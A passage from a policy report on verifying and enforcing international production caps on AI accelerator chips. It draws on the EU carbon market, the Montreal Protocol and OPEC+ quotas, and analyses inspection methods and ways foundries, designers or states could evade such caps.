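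Those percentages are an inexact measure of how many surplus allowances governments gave out. Allowances had a significant price for most of that time, so some plants probably cut their emissions to sell the allowances they saved. As the paper's title suggests, an unused allowance may mean that a government gave away too many or that a company burned less coal.

The price of an allowance reached about €30 a tonne in April 2006, then fell by more than half within weeks as governments' figures emerged and traders reacted to the surplus. By the end of 2007 an allowance cost a few cents. Companies could not carry allowances over into the second phase, so an extra one was almost worthless once everyone knew there would be enough.

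Even a small surplus can therefore make a cap useless. If DIGITIMES is right that the industry will make about 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, a world cap of 26.8 million, 3% higher, would not reduce production, but governments would still have to run the ledgers and inspections.

Penalties for companies could not fix this. A plant that came up short in the first phase owed €40 for each missing tonne and still had to hand in the allowance later. But a government paid no penalty for giving its industry too many allowances, while a strict government exposed its factories to higher costs than their foreign competitors faced. The Commission said it had to concede to heavy political lobbying to get the scheme started, according to EWEA's *Emissions trading scheme flawed allocation process exposed* (2007). EWEA, the wind industry's association, had an interest in a tighter limit because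 expensive carbon makes wind power more competitive.

When governments planned the second phase, from 2008 to 2012, they had better data on what their plants emitted, but they lowered the totals only slightly. Rogge, Schleich and Betz (2006) examined 18 of these plans and found that the totals were on average about 3% below those of the first phase and about 3% below actual emissions in 2005.

The Commission cut the second-phase plans by about a tenth overall. Poland and Estonia sued, and in 2009 an EU court ruled that the Commission had exceeded its powers by replacing their figures with its own. By then the EU had passed a law to replace the national plans from 2013 with a single EU-wide cap, which fell by a fixed amount each year, and common rules for how many free allowances a plant could get. EU legislators wanted to stop governments from treating similar factories differently and from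 favouring their own industries.

Europe's surplus carbon allowances went unused because plants had no reason to emit more carbon than their business required. Chip buyers, by contrast, want more accelerators than the industry can make, so a government that received too large a chip quota would probably see its companies use all the foundry capacity they could get. The mistake would produce extra computing power instead of cheap permits. The carbon market also had more than 10,000 plants, which made past emissions hard to establish, whereas governments dividing chip quotas could find the output of a few foundries in the foundries' order books.

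### CFCs under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set national limits on the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) rather than letting governments choose their own. CFCs, which industry used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, destroy the ozone layer. The treaty froze each industrial country's production near its 1986 level and then lowered it on a fixed schedule. Later changes set an end date of January 1996 for industrial countries and January 2010 for developing ones.

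The protocol measures output in a weighted unit, much as a chip quota could use TPP. A country multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne of it does relative to a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-113 has a potential of 0.8, so 100 tonnes of it count as 80 weighted tonnes. A producer therefore could not evade the limit by switching to a chemical that did more damage per tonne.

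The treaty also limits consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. With a production limit alone, a country could have closed its factories and imported the same chemicals. The equivalent in the table of invented chip quotas by country would be to limit the accelerators that Taiwan fabricates and those that the United States installs.

The United States turned both limits into allowances for companies. Under the programme described in the Federal Register (1995), the government's official journal, a company used up allowances whenever it made or imported a controlled chemical. It could trade them with other companies at home or, with some restrictions, abroad. A manufacturer needed both a production and a consumption allowance for each kilogram, while an importer needed only a consumption allowance.

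The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) based each firm's share on its past output. For CFC-11, production in 1986 gave DuPont a baseline of 33,830 tonnes, Allied-Signal 23,082 and Elf Atochem 21,822, according to eCFR's *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*. DuPont's consumption baseline was lower, at 32,054 tonnes according to eCFR, because its exports did not count as American consumption. These baselines were public, unlike the shares that MITI had in mind for Japanese chipmakers.

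A company's allowance each year was

baseline × the percentage that the law permitted that year.

The Clean Air Act permitted companies to make 80% of their baseline production in 1992, so DuPont could make 27,064 tonnes of CFC-11 before any trades. Under the rule for that period, as reproduced in EPA (2015), a company that transferred 1,000 tonnes of allowances to another lost 1,010 tonnes of its own, which slightly reduced total permitted production. Companies could also exceed their allowances to supply developing countries if they gave adequate assurances.

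Countries mostly complied. Worldwide use of CFCs fell by about 90% between 1986 and 2001. Russia and several other former Soviet states missed the 1996 deadline but reported their failure to the treaty's compliance committee. Russia closed its remaining CFC production by the end of 2000 with foreign funding.

A more troubling breach emerged in 2018, when atmospheric scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced roughly half the increase to eastern China, where illegal producers were apparently supplying foam manufacturers. China's government stepped up inspections, and emissions had fallen back by 2019. China had banned the chemical years before, and its official figures had not revealed the problem, which scientists discovered from air samples taken far from any factory.

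DuPont and its rivals had a reason to cooperate with limits on CFCs because they could sell substitutes, often at higher prices. In 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave producers and buyers in those countries a reason to want their governments to join. A cap on AI chips would give TSMC no new product to sell instead, and atmospheric measurements, which can reveal undeclared CFC production, would not reveal an undeclared foundry.

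### Oil quotas without penalties

OPEC has set output limits for most of its members since 1982. A wider group, OPEC+, includes Russia, Kazakhstan and other producers. Ministers agree on each country's target, and each government is then responsible for the companies that pump the oil. This is easy in many member countries because a state company controls most production. OPEC cannot fine a member or seize its oil, but it can ask for a plan to make up for past overproduction.

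Kazakhstan, Iraq, Russia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Oman together produced an average of 252,000 barrels a day above their targets between January 2024 and July 2025, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025). The figure of 4.779 million that reports often quote is the sum of the 19 monthly averages, and has to be divided by 19 to get the average for the whole period.

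The six had combined targets of around 20 million barrels a day, so the average excess was little more than 1%. That is a small excess for a system with no penalties, but a few countries caused most of it. Kazakhstan's output was about 1.8 million barrels a day for much of 2025, roughly a fifth above its target. Its energy minister said the government could not order cuts at the three largest fields because foreign oil companies such as Chevron led the projects there.

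Countries that have overproduced promise to stay below their targets later. In April 2025 Iraq planned monthly cuts that together came to 1.934 million barrels a day, and Kazakhstan planned cuts that came to 1.299 million on the same basis, according to S&P Global, which called the two countries "perennial quota busters". Argus Media warned that year, in *Opec overproducers outline new compensation plans*, that nothing guaranteed the cuts and that both countries had largely failed to deliver earlier ones.

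By February 2026 Kazakhstan still had to make up 3.488 million of past overproduction, about four fifths of the total for four countries, according to Interfax's *OPEC publishes new compensation schedules for four overproducing countries* (2026). The amount had more than doubled during the period in which Kazakhstan was meant to be reducing it. Clearing it by June would have required cuts of roughly half a million barrels a day, a third of the country's production target.

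OPEC judges members' output by estimates from several outside firms instead of their own reports, and analysts can follow tankers by satellite. Everyone in the group knew that Kazakhstan was overproducing, and most could say by how much, so a lack of data does not explain the overproduction.

Other members can retaliate only by pumping more. In March 2025 eight of them went ahead with an increase of 138,000 barrels a day from April. They cited healthier market conditions, but sources told Reuters that anger at Kazakhstan was one of the deciding factors, RTÉ reports. Saudi Arabia had done the same on a much larger scale in 1985 and 1986, when it tired of cutting its own output to make room for others, and the oil price collapsed. This punishment is rational for a cartel because a lower price hurts the cheat. But if members of a chip treaty punished China by making more AI chips, they would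 cause the increase in production that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

OPEC's purpose differs from a chip treaty's, since a member that pumps too much costs the others money but does not threaten their safety. Governments that feared a rival's AI might be more willing to punish a breach, or they might leave the treaty sooner. An oilfield is also much easier to expand in secret than a foundry that depends on Dutch lithography machines.

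### Why some quotas held

Having few producers makes a quota easier to administer but does not ensure compliance. The small number of CFC manufacturers made allowances easy to issue and audit. But Japan had only a handful of large DRAM makers, and their chips still leaked abroad for months. In Kazakhstan, three oil projects were enough to put the country far above its target. Two foundries are expected to make nearly all AI chips in 2027, so a government would find sub-allocation easy to administer, but the foundry's compliance would depend on its incentives.

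A quota can also be hard to end when there are only a few producers. Flamm observes that Japanese chipmakers continued to cooperate significantly in a key market from 1988 without obvious government pressure, possibly because they had learned how to do so under the arrangement. DRAM prices in the United States stayed well above the official floors even as MITI intervened less. If an AI chip cap expired, TSMC and a few large designers might likewise find it profitable to keep observing it.

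Whether buyers had substitutes mattered more. CFC users could change to other chemicals, and the companies selling those chemicals wanted the phase-out to continue. Computer makers could not replace DRAMs, so in 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a lobby group whose first project was the semiconductor agreement. When the two governments renegotiated it in 1991, they dropped the price floors. Buyers of accelerators have no good substitute either, and they include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have far more money and political influence than the computer makers had in 1989. A cap that offers these buyers no alternative might not last, even if every foundry complied.

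Independent data helped only where someone could act on it. Air samples led to a crackdown in China because the government chose to act on them, but years of accurate oil statistics have had little effect on Kazakhstan. In Europe, the data arrived after governments had given away the allowances. A chip treaty should therefore require a year or two of verified production figures before national shares are fixed, although foundries that expected the cap might raise their output in those years to claim a larger share.

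Penalties worked best when they reached the companies that controlled output. Japan's chipmakers had resisted requests from their own ministry, but they responded when American tariffs hit the laptops and televisions they also sold. For a foundry, the equivalent could be losing access to lithography machines, a penalty that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. This would hurt the foundry that overproduced without making anyone else build more chips. But it would give most of the power to the few countries that make the machines, and it would do little against a foundry that had already stockpiled the machines or learned to do without them.

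Relying on a national government can also fail when the government itself is at fault. The EU's €40 penalty gave companies a good reason to stay within their allowances, but governments had no incentive to keep those allowances scarce. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by fixing each country's limit before the EPA divided the American share among DuPont and its competitors. An AI chip treaty could likewise fix the size of each national quota and let Taiwan or the United States decide how to divide its share among its companies.

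## Which kind of quota can inspectors verify?

Under all three kinds of quota, inspectors would get their best figures from the same few factories and packaging plants. For a foundry quota, they could compare each foundry's output with its allowance. For a designer quota, they would also have to attribute every chip to its designer. For a state quota, they would have to add up the output of a country's companies and compare the total with the government's declaration.

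### Counting inside a foundry

Inspectors would probably begin with wafer starts. A foundry's production software tracks each batch of wafers through hundreds of steps, so its count should be accurate almost to the wafer. An inspector could test this count by picking batches from the database and looking for them on the factory floor, then picking batches on the floor and looking for them in the database. The second check matters more for a quota because it would reveal wafers the foundry hadn't recorded.

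Inspectors can tell which chips wafers carry from the photomasks used to make them, but not from the number of wafer starts. A photomask is a plate with the pattern for one layer of a chip, and each design needs its own set of several dozen. Lithography machines log which mask they use and how many wafers they expose through it. An inspector who knew which masks belonged to AI chips could use the logs to count AI chip wafers.

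Falsifying the mask records would be risky. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an interviewee with hardware manufacturing experience, who said that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's mask. Such a change needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail, and physical tests look for anomalies. But this is one person's account, and it concerns changes to a design, not the number of wafers made from it.

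Inspectors could roughly check the masks against the wafers, because a wafer that holds 60 large AI dies could hold hundreds of phone-sized ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors examine a sample of chips, possibly midway through production, for the required security features. They could tell from the same sample whether a supposed phone chip was as large as an accelerator, but they might not be able to distinguish an AI chip from a large server processor.

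To get from wafers to chips, inspectors also need test results. Machines test every finished die electrically and record which ones work, and inspectors could watch the tests on a random sample of wafers. Suppose yield varies between wafers with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points (an invented figure). The average of 100 wafers would then be within about 1.6 points of the true yield 95% of the time, because

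1.96 × 8 ÷ √100 ≈ 1.6.

In the invented example of a foundry that starts 100,000 wafers, with 60 dies on each wafer and two in every accelerator, each percentage point of yield adds 30,000 accelerators. The sampling error would be about 48,000 accelerators, or 2% of output. Inspectors would need to repeat the sample every few weeks, because yields usually improve as a foundry gains experience with a chip.

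Packaging output is the most direct measure. Inspectors can count finished accelerators one by one without estimating yield, and can see the HBM that helps identify an AI chip. The count should be very accurate if it covers every packaging line, but it comes months after the foundry starts the wafers.

Monitoring the gates of chip factories would be less useful than it was for missile plants. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed inspectors to monitor the perimeter of certain missile plants for thirteen years. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases x-ray it. Chips are much smaller, and a standard wafer carrier holds 25 wafers, enough for 600 of the example's accelerators at an 80% yield. One large lorry could hold 500 carriers, enough for 300,000 accelerators, so inspectors at the gate would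 have to open the carriers and count the wafers.

### The error from a misreported yield

If inspectors counted only wafers and accepted the foundry's own yield figure, their total could be badly wrong. Suppose the foundry in the example declares a yield of 70% when the true figure is 80%. It would have made 2.4 million accelerators but declared only 2.1 million, hiding 300,000, or 14% of the declared output. Checking wafer starts more carefully would not reveal the hidden accelerators, because the wafer count is correct.

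The size of the excess, as a share of declared output, depends only on the two yields:

excess = true yield ÷ declared yield − 1.

The same ten points therefore matter more when yields are low, as they often are for a new chip. A foundry that declared a 30% yield when the true yield was 40% would hide chips equal to a third of its declared output. The DIGITIMES forecast implies that TSMC will package about 22 million accelerators in 2027. If TSMC declared only seven of every eight, it would hide about 2.8 million, more than Amazon is expected to ship that year.

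Inspectors and foundries could also disagree in good faith about yield. Designers often sell dies with a few faulty cores switched off. A foundry might count such a die as a failure because it doesn't meet the full specification, but still deliver it for use in a cheaper accelerator. A quota would need to count a die as working if it ends up in an accelerator of any grade.

### Checking one stage against another

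A foundry that misreported its yield would also have to hide the consequences at every later stage. The table continues the example, assuming eight memory stacks per accelerator (also an invented figure). All numbers except wafer counts are in millions.

| What inspectors count | Expected at 70% yield | Found at 80% yield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
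| Rejected dies | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Finished accelerators | 2.1 | 2.4 | +0.3 |
| Memory stacks used | 16.8 | 19.2 | +2.4 |
| Accelerators installed or in storage | 2.1 | 2.4 | +0.3 |

The first sign would be a shortage of rejected dies. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty treats broken AI chips as working ones until officials certify that they have been destroyed. If a quota applied the same rule to dies, the foundry would have to hand over 1.8 million rejects but would have only 1.2 million. It could either keep the missing 600,000 on its account as working dies or explain where they had gone.

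Counting finished packages would be the simplest way to expose the gap, because the count doesn't depend on yield. But when TSMC both makes and packages a chip, it keeps both sets of records. A package count is therefore most useful when inspectors do it themselves or when another company does the packaging.

Memory makers provide more independent evidence. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron know how many stacks they have delivered, and SK Hynix and Micron have no foundry quota to protect. In the example, packagers would have used 2.4 million more stacks than the declared output required. They could attribute some of the difference to packages that failed in assembly, but to explain all of it they would have to claim they had ruined one stack in eight.

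They could more plausibly say that the extra stacks were still in the warehouse. 2.4 million stacks are only six and a half weeks' supply at 19.2 million a year, so inspectors would have to count the stock at the start and end of the year as well as the deliveries. Inspectors would also need to know how many stacks each model contains, since Nvidia may sell versions of one chip with different amounts of memory. This check would miss accelerators without HBM, such as those of the American company Groq.

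Inspectors can count installed chips as a last check, but this count comes late because many chips wait months for electricity or a finished building. To verify an annual quota, inspectors would also have to count chips in storage and in transit.

### Orders, serial numbers and data centres

Under a designer quota, inspectors would compare the permits in the central register with the foundry's invoices, the packager's deliveries and the designer's shipping records. Baker and colleagues class financial audits as only a supplementary method because companies can forge documents, although forgery is harder when employees can safely report it.

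A serial number on each accelerator would make these records easier to match. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes unique identifiers and a register of advanced chips, followed by chain-of-custody records and random audits. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that governments could set up a register of owners and locations in less than a year, but warn that basic serial numbers would not withstand a determined adversary. A designer could, for example, print the same number on two chips. They estimate that more secure identifiers, such as a secret key stored inside the chip, would take one to three years.

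Scher and Thiergart describe data centre visits to confirm that a random sample of the registered chips is present. These visits would reveal chips that someone had moved or sold, but not chips made in excess of a quota, which would be in the racks but missing from the register. To find those, inspectors would have to choose chips from the racks and look them up in the register.

If the 300,000 hidden accelerators were spread evenly among 2.1 million registered ones, one chip in eight would be unregistered. The chance that 50 randomly chosen chips would all be in the register is

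(7/8)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001,

or about one in 800. Even a very small sample would almost certainly reveal the excess. But if the designer kept the hidden chips in a building that inspectors didn't know about, a sample of any size would miss them.

Electricity use might lead inspectors to such a building. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so 300,000 would draw about 390 megawatts. Inspectors would be much more likely to overlook that load if it were spread across dozens of sites than if it were all in one place. Comparing power use with the declared number of chips also works poorly when a building contains both old and new chips, or AI chips alongside other computers.

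Public information is not nearly good enough to replace inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15%. Epoch AI was looking for large, visible sites, and inspectors with legal access would find many more. Even so, the 4.5 million chips it did not trace to a specific company are more than twice the output allowed in the example.

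A data-centre inventory also measures a year's production only indirectly, because it counts the whole stock. Inspectors would have to subtract last year's total and add back the chips that companies scrapped. Missing 1% of 20.2 million chips would make the result wrong by about 200,000, almost a tenth of the quota in the example. Inventories are better for finding chips that should not exist than for measuring how many a designer made.

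### Testing a government's declaration

Inspectors can't check a national total without checking the companies behind it. If Taiwan declared 1.6 million accelerators and gave no further details, an outside body would have no way to estimate the error. The companies' errors might not cancel out, since all of them would have a reason to underreport.

A useful declaration would list each plant's wafer starts and output, each company's share, and the chips in storage. Scher and colleagues' treaty requires something similar for existing chips. Governments must register the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of chips in clusters above the monitoring threshold. They must do so within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A production declaration could follow the same timetable.

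The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an outside body that checks governments' declarations of nuclear material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no known case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under the agency's comprehensive safeguards. Inspections at declared sites therefore seem to work well, or at least deter cheating there.

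Undeclared sites are a much bigger problem. The agency has investigated secret nuclear facilities in four countries. It learned of the sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence services. In Iraq, it had special powers that the UN Security Council granted after the Gulf War. The standard agreements allow special inspections elsewhere, but the agency rarely conducts them, partly because governments expect it to have credible evidence of a violation first.

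Sometimes the agency has learned something just by asking. Syria said certain material was for radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. Chip inspectors could similarly check a government's explanation against invoices from memory makers and equipment suppliers, which the government did not write.

A chip treaty would probably also rely on intelligence services, and only a few countries have strong ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that other members might trust the United States and China to watch each other, because each would want to catch the other violating the treaty, but this is less reassuring for a country that suspects both.

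Where inspectors must go to verify a state quota also depends on how the quota attributes chips to countries. If it counts chips where they are fabricated, inspectors can check Taiwan's declaration in Taiwan. If it counts them by the designer's nationality, inspectors would have to check much of the American declaration in Taiwan too. If it counts installed chips, inspectors would need access to data centres in every country that has a share.

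### How many sites and companies?

The table compares the workload under each design. The numbers are approximate, and the factories are the same ones in each row.

| Quota holder | Accounts to check | Where inspectors count output | Main cross-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Two to four companies | Fewer than 20 fabs, plus packaging plants | Three memory makers |
| Designer | About a dozen companies | The same fabs and packaging plants | Memory makers, customers and hundreds of data centres |
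| State, by place of fabrication | At least three governments | The same fabs and packaging plants | Company records and foreign intelligence |
| State, by place of installation | Potentially dozens of governments | Hundreds of data centres | Foundry and packaging records |

Scher and Thiergart put the number of fabs, or chip factories, that made the most advanced AI chips in 2024 at fewer than 20. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) refers to "dozens" of highly advanced fabs, perhaps using a broader definition. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate of roughly 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Not all of them contain AI chips, and the number has probably grown since.

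The AI supply chain has few companies by the standards of arms control. Belfield notes that many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each type of equipment on the international control list for nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Of these options, a foundry quota is the easiest to verify because inspectors have the fewest accounts to check and the least need to work out whose chips are whose. But it is only modestly easier than a designer quota if inspectors count chips at the packaging plant in both cases. The designer quota also requires them to determine whether a chip belongs to Google or Amazon, and an error there would change the companies' shares but not the world total. State quotas based on where chips are installed are clearly the hardest to verify.

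### What researchers consider feasible

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, including inventory audits, as "High", their top rating, which means that they know of no major technological hurdle. They estimate that governments could design and implement it in less than a year. However, they assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks, call their assumptions very optimistic, and have low confidence in most of their ratings.

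Barnett and colleagues are more cautious about the same task. They rate fab inspections, including checks that a plant makes no more than a maximum number of chips, as "medium", meaning that implementing them would take significant effort. They rate tracking shipments, inspecting data centres periodically and spotting new fabs as "high". Scher worked on both papers, so the lower rating isn't outside criticism, and the papers use slightly different scales.

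Barnett and colleagues expect a complete halt in production to be much easier to verify than a cap on output. Rival governments could use satellite images and electricity use to check whether a fab had shut down completely. But a fab that had stopped making AI chips and still made phone chips would look busy, so inspectors would have to go inside, as they would for a quota.

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten judged that tracking every new AI chip from the fab to a monitored data centre would be technically sufficient today, because so few companies make the chips, the memory and the chipmaking machines. If tracking failed, governments could still halt production. They left out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, including whether TSMC or the Taiwanese government would let foreign inspectors in.

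Their comparison of eight proposals also lists fab inspections in only three: the one by Scher and Thiergart, the one in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, and the one by Harack and colleagues (2025), which also covers production tracking and a register of chip locations. Neither of the two proposals with production caps is among them, although Scher and colleagues' treaty does require monitoring of chip plants. The comparison does not rate how well the measures would work.

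Baker and colleagues propose following random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, recording who owned them and where they were. They think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start relatively soon, since neither needs new technology, but they don't know how well these would work against a small, loyal group. They consider existing chips particularly challenging because nobody has tracked them from the start.

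Verifying how many chips are made requires much less new technology than verifying what people do with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties most need, such as on-chip meters that count operations, are also the least mature. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely. A production quota doesn't need them, because inspectors can count chips without knowing what they will compute.

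The simpler methods have not been tested for this purpose. Scher and Thiergart leave the details of tracking chip production to future work, and no government appears to have published a trial in which inspectors tried to measure a foundry's AI chip output independently. The 2% sampling error above is therefore only an illustration. Governments could measure the actual error in a trial at one packaging plant before agreeing on a cap.

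### Yields, designs and other trade secrets

Foundries have good reason to object to inspections. A customer who knew TSMC's yield could estimate its costs and bargain for a lower price, and a rival could learn how far it trailed TSMC. Photomasks contain customers' designs, which TSMC has promised to protect. The inspectors might come from China or the United States, whose governments both want stronger domestic chip industries.

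Counting finished packages would avoid much of this. An inspector who stands at the end of a packaging line doesn't need to see masks, test results or the fab itself. But the problem returns as soon as inspectors compare stages. Anyone who knows that 100,000 wafers with 60 dies each produced 2.4 million two-die accelerators can calculate the yield:

2,400,000 × 2 ÷ (100,000 × 60) = 80%.

The cross-check that catches a falsely reported yield also reveals the true one. A treaty could limit this disclosure by having one team count wafers and another count packages. A small secure office would compare the totals and report only whether they agreed within an allowed margin. Foundries could also give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each day's records, which would not reveal their contents but would later show whether anyone had altered them. Inspectors would ask for the original records only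 when the totals disagreed.

Arms control already has other safeguards. Baker and colleagues note that host-country staff have accompanied nuclear inspectors continuously for decades, and they suggest limiting staff interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices out of AI training facilities, and a chip treaty could apply the same rule to fabs. For inspections that require examining a design, Scher and Thiergart suggest using a small group of experts from each country under strict information security.

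Inspectors would still remember what they saw, though a government could reduce that risk by banning them from working for a chip company for several years afterwards. Foundries might accept the remaining risk more readily under a foundry quota than under a designer quota, because inspectors could verify a foundry's total without learning how many chips each customer had ordered. A designer quota would disclose those numbers to the register, including the size of orders that cloud companies now keep secret.

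### Chips that a foundry count misses

Even a perfect count covers only the factories that inspectors know about and can enter. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible for now because it would be too large and complex. Scher and Thiergart likewise think that tracking critical equipment, such as extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, could probably prevent covert production for years.

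A well-known factory outside the treaty is a more immediate problem. If China did not join, inspectors could count every chip at TSMC and still miss SMIC's output, which DIGITIMES forecasts at about 3.7 million accelerators in 2027. That is more than twelve times the number hidden by the false yield in the example. Tracking extreme ultraviolet machines would not limit SMIC either, since it has so far made its AI chips with older equipment. Treaty members could estimate SMIC's output from imports of materials and the chips that appear in Chinese data centres, but much less precisely than by counting.

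Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become more feasible as dangerous AI takes less computing power to build, because less advanced fabs would then be good enough. They recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. A treaty that covered older processes would need many more inspectors, since far more companies can make chips with them.

Data-centre inventories are useful here despite their errors, because they include chips from any factory. Suppose inspected foundries have delivered 2.1 million accelerators, none of which are still in storage or transit. If inspectors then find 2.3 million newly installed accelerators, the other 200,000 must have come from older stocks, from inspected foundries whose deliveries were undercounted, or from a factory that nobody was counting. Serial numbers and the dies themselves would help inspectors work out which.

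## How could each kind of holder evade its quota?

A quota holder has a reason to cheat if the profit on an extra chip is larger than the fine it can expect to pay. If G is the profit, p the chance that inspectors discover the chip and F the fine, cheating pays on average when

G > p × F.

This assumes that the holder keeps the profit even if inspectors catch it. Inspectors deter the holder only if their chance of catching it is higher than G ÷ F.

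One possible value for F comes from US export law, which allows fines of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. Suppose, using invented figures, that a designer sells an accelerator for $30,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000 to make it. The designer would gain $20,000 and risk a fine of up to $60,000, so any chance of detection above one in three would deter it. The foundry might receive $2,000 of the $10,000 and keep half of that as profit. It would risk a fine of up to $4,000 to gain $1,000, so any chance above one in four would deter it.

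The foundry is easier to deter than the designer at these prices, but the designer could pay it to take the risk. If the designer secretly paid an extra $5,000 per chip, the foundry would make $6,000 on a $7,000 sale, and inspectors would need a 43% chance of catching it to deter it. The designer would still have $15,000 per chip left.

Under a foundry quota, TSMC could offer an uncounted chip to whichever designer paid most, so the two companies would share the gain. A designer that held the quota would probably keep most of the gain, but it would have to deceive the foundry or pay it to keep quiet, because the foundry is supposed to refuse orders without a permit. Under a state quota, the companies would keep the profit after tax, and their government, which nobody could fine, would get the tax and perhaps the use of the chips.

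### What companies pay when they are caught

Actual fines are often well below the maximum. The table shows four US export cases, all involving sales to SMIC or Huawei.

| Company and year of fine | Illegal transactions ($ millions) | Fine ($ millions) | Fine as a share of transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, 2026 | 126 | 252.5 | 200% |
| Exyte, 2026 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 54% |
| Bosch, 2026 | 72 | 36 | 50% |
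| Seagate, 2023 | 1,100 | 300 | 27% |

Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, sent partly built equipment from Massachusetts to South Korea, finished it there and shipped it to SMIC without a licence (Mondaq, *Export Enforcement Update*). It was fined $252 million, the legal maximum and the second-highest penalty in the history of the Bureau of Industry and Security (Fenwick, *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*, 2026). The engineering company Exyte was fined $1.5 million for unlicensed transfers to SMIC, and its decision to report itself influenced the settlement (Mondaq, *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million For Unlicensed Transfers To China's SMIC*). Bosch, which supplied Huawei, is to pay $36 million over $72 million in "illicit" sales (Morales, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*, 2026). Seagate also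 supplied Huawei (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*).

At Bosch's rate, the fine on the hypothetical $30,000 accelerator would be $15,000. The designer would still make $5,000 even if inspectors caught it every time. A quota would need a harsher penalty, such as the three-year export ban the bureau imposed on Applied Materials, which is suspended as long as the company pays its fine and completes two audits.

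Small excesses are the hardest to deter because inspectors may not notice them. If their count of TSMC's 22 million accelerators were uncertain by 2%, the company could make up to 440,000 extra without clearly exceeding its quota. At $20,000 of profit each, whoever sold those chips would make $8.8 billion.

### Evasion that works under any quota

Some forms of evasion, such as misreporting yield and passing new chips off as old ones, are equally available to all three kinds of holder, so they are no reason to prefer one over another. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, of the 4.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company, about 1.1 million are somewhere in China and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of small and unknown owners. With records this poor, a company could claim it bought 100,000 new chips before the cap began. Governments could prevent this by registering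 existing chips first.

A factory outside the treaty would also undermine any of the three kinds of quota. Huawei's current products show how a designer can move to one. Many of the dies in its 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, reportedly came from TSMC, while Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 of 2026 to depend much more on SMIC. For the newer chip, Huawei shrank the two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, probably because SMIC's yields are worse on large dies. If China stayed out of the treaty, a cap on TSMC would give other designers a reason to accept similar compromises.

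A finished chip that is smuggled has already counted against someone's quota. US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling worth billions of dollars, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, but all of those chips could have come from a foundry within its allowance. Smuggling would breach a quota only if the treaty assigned chips to the country where they are installed. Even then, a country that had reached its limit could rent computing power abroad instead.

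### Nvidia's redesigned chips for China

A designer can also change its product so that the rule no longer covers it. Nvidia did this legally after October 2022, when the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed (how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips). A chip that exceeded only one limit was still allowed.

US officials expected Nvidia to need years to design such a chip, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. But Nvidia's chips contain electrical fuses that the company can blow after manufacturing, normally to switch off a defective part. Nvidia blew fuses on its A100 to lower the interconnect speed without reducing the processing power, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, based on the H100, needed minor re-engineering.

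Former officials told CSIS that the Biden administration realised by December 2022 that the rule was not working. The administration did not change the limits until October 2023, when the H800 had been on sale for nearly seven months (IFP's *The H20 Problem*). Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China in the year to October 2023, though this includes chips with little use in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s.

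Nvidia then offered China the H20, which has much less processing power but plenty of fast memory, and reportedly shipped a million of them in 2024. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, or 15% of the H100's. A designer with a quota in TPP could therefore make more than six H20s in place of one H100. The H20s would be worse for training large models but possibly better for running them, because the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

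A chip just below the treaty's definition would be more valuable still, since it would not count at all. If the definition began at a TPP of 4,800, as the main US category does, ten chips with a TPP of 4,799 would provide the computing power of three H100s without using any quota. Foundries and states would benefit as much as the designer, because their quotas would not cover the chip either.

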